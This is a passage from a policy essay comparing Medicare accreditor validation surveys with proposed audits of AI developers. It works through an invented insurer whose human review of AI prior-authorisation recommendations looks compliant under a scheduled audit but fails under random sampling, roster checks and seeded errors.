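An accreditor avoids a miss by citing a comparable deficiency, even if it rates the problem as less serious. But a single miss counts against the whole survey, no matter how many other problems the accreditor finds.

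The latest figures are from fiscal years 2019 and 2020, for which CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives hospital disparity rates of 42 and 45 percent. CMS suspended validation surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did none in 2021. The 2020 figure comes from only 40 surveys, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 60 percent.

| Facilities and fiscal year | Validation surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate |
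|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
| Hospitals, 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% |
| Outpatient surgery centres, 2019 | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% |

The rate is low for home health agencies, which treat patients in their own homes, because state surveyors rarely found anything serious there, not because accreditors surveyed them better. When state surveyors did find something serious, the accreditor had missed something in seven cases out of eight, the same proportion as for hospitals in 2019. The disparity rate depends on both how many serious deficiencies exist and how many the accreditor misses, so a regulator who adopted it for AI auditors would need to publish both numbers.

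Many of the missed deficiencies involved buildings. In 2019 and 2020, state surveyors cited hospitals 165 times for faults with sprinklers, and accreditors missed 53 of them. CMS considers fire safety the main cause of high disparity rates, but it isn't the only one. In 2019, the Joint Commission missed serious deficiencies in other areas of health and safety in 31 percent of its validation surveys, compared with 23 percent for the physical environment.

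### The accreditors' objections

In June 2026 CMS published its final rule on accreditors, *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), with a summary of the comments it had received. Most commenters on validation surveys wanted CMS to phase them out. They said that a second full survey burdened hospitals and that states lacked the surveyors to do it. They also argued that comparing a hospital at two different times could not show how well the accreditor had worked.

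The time gap explains some misses better than others. A ward can become short of nurses within 60 days, but a wall that lacks a fire barrier in May almost certainly lacked one in April. A hospital might also comply more carefully while the accreditor is there than it does afterwards. The disparity rate would then partly measure that change in behavior, which would be unfair to the accreditor's surveyors but useful to anyone who wants to know how the hospital runs on ordinary days.

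The measure also counts the state's findings as correct and leaves out problems that only the accreditor's surveyors found. Two careful teams will sometimes disagree, so it would be fairer to compare how often the accreditor and the state disagree with how often two state teams disagree about the same hospital.

A small sample makes a disparity rate less certain but doesn't raise it on average. CMS warns that small samples may produce higher rates, and gives the example of an accreditor with 12 misses, whose rate would be 16 percent with 77 surveys and 32 percent with 38. That example keeps the number of misses at 12, but half as many surveys would normally find about half as many misses.

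These objections probably account for part of the disparity rate, but they seem less likely to explain why accreditors missed something at 42 of the 48 hospitals where the state found a serious deficiency.

### Observers instead of a second survey

In February 2024, CMS proposed keeping the second survey and adding government observers to accompany the accreditor's surveyors. The final rule, which takes effect on 16 June 2027, keeps only the observers. The AHA notes that CMS dropped the second survey to reduce the burden on providers. The whole rule will cost about $2.6 million a year, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026).

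Each surveyor will generally have one observer. CMS (2026) told state agencies in a memo that a "process disparity rate" will replace the old measure. Joint Commission's *Proportion of Deemed Facilities Receiving Validation Surveys* already defines the disparity rate by what observers notice during the accreditor's own survey, so new figures will not be comparable with the old 42 percent. Accreditors with poor scores will have to submit a public correction plan. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* gives the deadline as 10 business days.

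Observers can see why an accreditor misses problems, which a second survey can't show. During 30 pilot surveys in 2018 and 2019, observers found that some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some relied on yes-or-no checklists, and some may have accepted what staff told them without checking records or observing for themselves. The surveyors did this in front of government observers, so they probably do it at least as often when unobserved.

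But the observation effect applies to surveyors as well as nurses. A surveyor who would normally take a nurse's word may check the record because an observer is watching. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed surveys, but it says the pilots eased this concern because the same surveyors seldom appeared twice. That is some evidence that accreditors didn't send special teams, but it doesn't show whether ordinary surveyors worked harder while someone was watching.

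In the pilots, accreditors knew beforehand that observers were coming. The rule requires observed surveys to be unannounced to the accreditor as well as the hospital, but CMS says scheduling problems may force it to be flexible. Without the second survey, CMS loses its only routine check on what accreditors find when nobody is watching. State surveyors will still investigate complaints about accredited hospitals, but those visits aren't a representative sample.

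### Accreditors' conflicts of interest

The rule also restricts the consulting that accreditors sell. CMS (2026) reports that it began investigating this business after a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article and found that accreditors often sold consulting to facilities just before surveying them. Under the rule, accreditors may not sell mock surveys or other consulting in the run-up to a real survey, and they may not sell consulting in response to a complaint. Owners and employees of an accreditor who have an interest in a hospital may not take part in its survey or see the survey records.

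Accreditors may still sell consulting early in the three-year cycle, and hospitals may buy it from other firms at any time. More importantly, each hospital will still choose and pay its accreditor, and can switch to a competitor if it finds the accreditor too strict.

Accreditors show some signs of leniency. In fiscal year 2021, they carried out 1,186 hospital surveys and reported 21 denials of accreditation. CMS says that accreditors sometimes graded deficiencies as less serious than their own survey reports justified, which may have made denials rarer than they should have been. Some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety, which the new rule will prevent. None of this proves that fees caused the leniency, since surveyors may have been badly trained.

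CMS can also punish an accreditor by shortening its approval, which can last up to six years. In July 2020, CMS approved the Joint Commission for only two years, largely because of pressure to improve its performance, according to PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*.

### The independence of AI auditors

Developers covered by the Illinois act will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. The act refers auditors to generally accepted standards, which in accounting require the auditor to be independent of the client. Accountants have detailed rules on what independence means, but standards for AI audits are at an early stage. Even an auditor who has no shares in the developer and no friends there may want to be hired again the next year.

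The shortage of auditors makes this worse. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) says the act describes a profession that does not exist. An auditor with only a handful of possible clients may go out of business if it loses one, although a developer can't easily shop around for a lenient auditor when there are so few.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers, standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and people would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the reverse. The paper also calls for other ways of paying auditors. Disclosing fees would be useful in itself, since the low price of audits in Gujarat was a clue that nobody was doing the work. Outsiders would have reason to be suspicious if an auditor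 offered a Level 2 audit for a tenth of the paper's estimated cost.

The paper also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, but the new body would also supervise them.

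Such a body could re-check audits and punish careless auditors, but that would be only part of the Gujarat system. When Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, it still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

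A state could go further, because it can make audits compulsory. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign each of them an auditor at random for a fixed fee. The regulator would first have to exclude auditors with ties to the developer or without the right expertise, which might leave only two or three because so few are qualified. Even a random choice between two auditors would prevent the developer from picking the more lenient one. Assigning the auditor for several years would keep changeovers rare, provided the developer could not end the contract early.

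### The cost of re-checking

Repeating a sample of the auditor's work costs less than paying for every audit twice. The Gujarat backchecks covered a fifth of readings, and in 2019 state surveyors repeated about 7 percent of accreditors' hospital surveys. If a repeat costs as much as the original, re-checking a fifth of the work on a $1 million audit adds $200,000.

When fewer audits are re-checked, the penalty for leniency must be larger to deter it. Suppose an auditor expects to gain $200,000 by keeping a client happy, and a re-check would expose a lenient report half the time. If the chance of a re-check is one in five, the penalty must exceed $2 million. If the chance is 7 percent, it must exceed $5.7 million. Losing accreditation, and with it every client, might cost an auditor that much, but losing a bonus would not.

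Sampling whole audits works for thousands of hospitals but not for five AI developers. If a regulator repeated one of the five audits each year, it would learn little about the other four. It would do better to re-check part of every audit. A second auditor could re-read a fifth of the cases the first examined, and draw some new cases from the full list to check that the original sample was random.

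Stored logs also largely resolve the accreditors' complaint about timing. If both auditors read the same unaltered record of how an engineer closed a flag in February, a change at the company since then can't explain why they disagree. A second auditor can't repeat interviews or visits exactly, because people may answer or behave differently the next time.

The second auditor must not depend on the developer or on the first auditor. That may be difficult in a field where most evaluators know each other and may want to work together later. State surveyors were able to check accreditors partly because they worked for neither the accreditor nor the hospital. A regulator of AI audits could likewise employ a few people of its own to re-check them.

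## One oversight process audited in two ways

A hypothetical health insurer uses AI to handle prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer's permission before giving a treatment. Each working day the AI reads 1,000 requests and recommends approving or denying each one. A nurse or doctor then reviews the recommendation and accepts or changes it. The insurer's policy requires at least three minutes of human review for every case.

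On ordinary days four reviewers work seven hours each, a total of 1,680 minutes, or about 1.7 minutes a case. The policy requires three minutes a case, or 3,000 minutes a day, which is more than even seven reviewers could work. If the four never paused and gave the full three minutes to as many cases as possible, they would reach only 560, so at least 440 of the 1,000 reviews each day must break the policy.

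### The scheduled audit

In February the insurer and an auditor schedule a visit for May. For the week of the visit, the manager borrows four more reviewers from another department, because her staff will be busy answering questions and she doesn't want patients to wait. With eight reviewers, each has 3.4 minutes a case, which is enough time to follow the policy.

The auditor reads the policy and confirms from the training records that every reviewer has completed the course. A reviewer then demonstrates the process by opening a patient's medical record, comparing it with the coverage criteria and accepting the AI's recommendation after four minutes. The manager hands over 20 finished cases. She chose complete files that an outsider could follow, and these tend to be the ones reviewers spent more time on. Reviewers spent at least three minutes on each of the 20 cases, and the insurer passes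 the audit.

Nobody has lied. The policy exists, the training took place, and the reviewer does work like that when he has time. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude that reviews normally take three minutes. If she had drawn 20 cases at random from ordinary days, the chance of all 20 meeting the rule would have been less than one in 100,000.

Real reviews of insurers can have a similar gap. In November 2026 UnitedHealth Group published a review of how its insurance arm writes the medical policies it uses in coverage decisions. Its chief executive, Hemsley, wrote in *A message from our CEO* that the outside reviewers examined nine policies and found that all nine met their criteria. Pifer Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review did not cover how the company applies its policies to the more than 48 million people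 it insures. A company that pays for its own review can still agree to a random sample of past work. UnitedHealth did so for another review, of 200 randomly selected home visits from 2025, according to the Becker's article *UnitedHealth*.

American state insurance regulators have drafted a questionnaire about insurers' use of AI, which 12 states tested between March and September 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, from the regulators' association (NAIC), asks for the insurer's written AI programme and the document and page that cover each of 16 subjects, including staff training. It also asks whether there is a human in the loop and whether the insurer cut staff when it brought in the AI. It doesn't ask how long reviews take or request a sample of decisions, though regulators can use the answers to plan a closer examination. The invented insurer could truthfully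 answer that a human reviews every case.

### The resistant audit

Suppose a second auditor examines the same insurer using methods that are hard to prepare for. Her contract lets her visit on any working day and get records directly from the payroll and computing departments.

The auditor picks a random date, a Tuesday in October, and finds four reviewers with 1,000 cases to review. Within two hours the manager has called in two colleagues to help, so the auditor's first count is more reliable. It shows that the insurer was short of reviewers that morning, though the manager says it was a bad day.

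To test that explanation, the auditor compares past rosters with the caseload. She gets the hours of everyone who had a reviewer's login from April to September, and the server's count of recommendations. On 120 of the 125 working days, four reviewers had about 1,000 cases to review. The other five days were the week of the May audit. At 440 a day, at least 52,800 reviews broke the policy in six months. She has shown this without opening case files or relying on anyone's account, but she doesn't yet know which cases were affected or what the reviewers skipped.

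For that she needs a random sample. Before naming any cases, she copies the full list and the review log so that nobody can tidy up the ones she chooses. She then draws 59 at random from both review teams and all six months, with no two from the same day. A sample with no failures would have put the failure rate below 5 percent, but 41 of the reviews took less than three minutes (69 percent, confidence interval 57 to 80), and in 22 the reviewer never opened the patient's medical record.

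The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done something similar with real insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to ordinary Medicare. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), investigators obtained lists of nearly 283,000 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They drew 500 at random, of which 430 proved eligible for review. Specialists in coverage rules checked all 430, and physicians also read the medical records in 162. The investigators estimated that 13 percent of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

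Some insurers reversed a sampled denial after HHS OIG asked for the file, so an auditor should judge each decision as it stood before her request. Another insurer found that the error behind one sampled claim may have affected 163 others. The investigators couldn't verify that insurers had handed over every relevant record, and the invented auditor has the same problem with any document that never reached the insurer's system.

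Over the next three months she places 50 seeded errors in the queue. Each recommends denying an invented patient a treatment that the attached record clearly justifies. The reviewers catch 28, or 56 percent (confidence interval 42 to 69). They catch 27 of the 33 where they opened the record and only 1 of the other 17. This suggests they can recognise a wrong denial when they check the record, although they may also open a record because something already seems odd.

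She also picks six people from the payroll and interviews them in private: the four regular reviewers, one of those who helped in May, and one who left in the summer. Three of the regular reviewers say they open the record only when the AI's summary looks strange. The former reviewer says the team leader asked every afternoon how many cases were left, but never asked how many recommendations they had changed. The interviews show that managers knew about the workload, which she couldn't have learned from the log. The log supports what the reviewers told her about the records, so she can report that problem without exposing any of them.

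Finally, a second auditor re-checks 11 of the 109 sampled and seeded cases without seeing her conclusions, and agrees with her on ten. In the eleventh, the reviewer had opened the file twice, for more than three minutes in total. She goes back through the short reviews, finds one more like it and lowers her count from 41 to 39. Eleven cases are enough to catch a mistake she makes often, but not an occasional one. Even if he had agreed with her on all 11, up to 24 percent of her findings could have been wrong.

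### Appeals as a check on outcomes

The auditor has shown that reviewers break the policy and miss planted errors, but not that real patients lose treatment they should have had. She can look for evidence of that in denials that the insurer reversed on appeal.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied an average of 12 percent of non-urgent requests in 2025. Suppose the insurer denies requests at the same rate, which makes 15,000 denials in six months. Patients appeal 1,500 of them and win 1,000. The auditor matches these appeals with the review log and finds that reviewers had not opened the medical record in 52 percent of the denials the insurer later reversed, compared with 26 percent of those it upheld.

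This fits the idea that skipping the record leads to wrong denials, but reversals may have another cause. KFF, a health policy research organisation, points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed. If the doctor sent it only with the appeal, a careful reviewer would also have denied the original request. The auditor therefore has to read some of the reversed cases to see what changed.

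Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, any denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This may make insurers look harder at the first appeal, so the higher rate could partly reflect better handling of appeals rather than worse first decisions. A reversal rate of zero can also mean that nobody appealed, and insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals.

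Patients appealed 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The health department's inspector general studied 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 on admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people after a hospital stay. PALTmed (2026), an association for nursing home medicine, reports that patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials and that the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. At least 17 percent of all the denials were therefore overturned, and the appeals provide no information about the 82 percent that nobody challenged.

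At the invented insurer, the 1,000 reversals are 7 percent of all denials. If the unchallenged denials were as weak as the challenged ones, the figure would be 67 percent. The true figure is probably between the two, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal. To narrow the range, the auditor would need physicians to read a random sample of all denials, as the federal investigators did. She would also need to sample approvals, because patients seldom appeal an approval, even for a treatment they don't need.

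### How the resistant audit can mislead

If reviewers at this insurer left files open to inflate their review times, the auditor could detect it by comparing the log with the roster. A log showing three minutes for each of 1,000 cases adds up to 3,000 minutes, but four reviewers work only 1,680 minutes in total, so they must have had several files open at once. With eight reviewers, the total would be plausible, and the auditor would have to rely on the seeded errors to tell whether reviewers were reading the files or just leaving them open.

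Planted errors can mislead in either direction. If the invented patients have no earlier claims, reviewers may learn to spot them, and the 56 percent catch rate will be too high. If some of the planted errors are debatable, a reviewer who accepts one hasn't necessarily failed, and the rate will be too low. The federal investigators counted a denied treatment as medically necessary only after a panel of three physicians agreed. The auditor could have a similar panel check her planted errors before she uses them.

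A harder problem is that short reviews do little damage if the AI is nearly always right. Suppose eight reviewers would open every record and catch 82 percent of errors, the rate for seeded cases in which reviewers opened the record. The four extra reviewers would add 28 hours of work a day.

| Wrong recommendations by the AI each day | Missed with four reviewers | Missed with eight reviewers | Extra hours of review per mistake prevented |
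|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 108 |

With 20 errors a day, the extra staff are probably worth paying for. With one error a day, the insurer is still breaking its own policy and the auditor should report it, but hiring four people may not be the best remedy. The insurer could instead tell its reviewers to concentrate on the 120 cases a day in which the AI recommends denial. Four reviewers would then have 14 minutes for each case, though they would no longer catch wrong approvals. The auditor needs to know how often the AI is wrong before she can advise on this. She can't learn this from the seeded errors, because she decided how many to plant, so she needs specialists to judge a random sample of real recommendations.

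### Staff days and priorities

The resistant audit takes the auditors almost four times as many working days as the scheduled one. The day counts are rough estimates for the invented insurer.

| Task | Scheduled audit, staff days | Resistant audit, staff days |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and training records | 2 | 1 |
| Visit by two auditors | 2 | 2 |
| Rosters and caseload | 0 | 1 |
| Reading cases | 1 (20 cases) | 3 (59 cases) |
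| Writing, testing and scoring 50 seeded errors | 0 | 12 |
| Private interviews | 0 | 2 |
| Appeals | 0 | 2 |
| Re-check | 0 | 1 |
| Report | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 27 |

Including the insurer's own work changes the comparison. The four borrowed reviewers spent a combined 20 working days on the May audit, which brings its total to 27 as well.

An auditor who has only seven days can still do much better than the scheduled audit. She should start by comparing rosters with the caseload. This takes a day, covers every day of the past six months, and uses payroll and server records that the insurer keeps for other reasons. The comparison would be enough to show that the policy was failing at this insurer, but it would not reveal a problem where there are plenty of reviewers who don't pay attention.

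Next she should draw 20 cases at random herself, which will take no longer to read than 20 the manager picked. If all 20 are sound, she can conclude only that fewer than 14 percent of reviews are faulty, but at this insurer she would probably find a short review among the first two or three. Third, she should spend two days on private interviews, which can reveal causes that nobody logs. With a day for the policy and two for the report, this fills her seven days.

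If she has more time, she should check the appeals and then read the remaining 39 cases. A re-check takes only a day, and a small auditor without colleagues could exchange re-checks with another firm. A visit on a random date is less urgent when the past rosters are reliable, because it adds one day to the 125 she has already examined. If she doubts the payroll or the log, she should visit earlier and count the reviewers herself.

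Testing with seeded errors comes last because it takes 12 days and needs the insurer's help. She should do it sooner if the rosters and sampled cases look clean, because neither shows whether reviewers notice mistakes.
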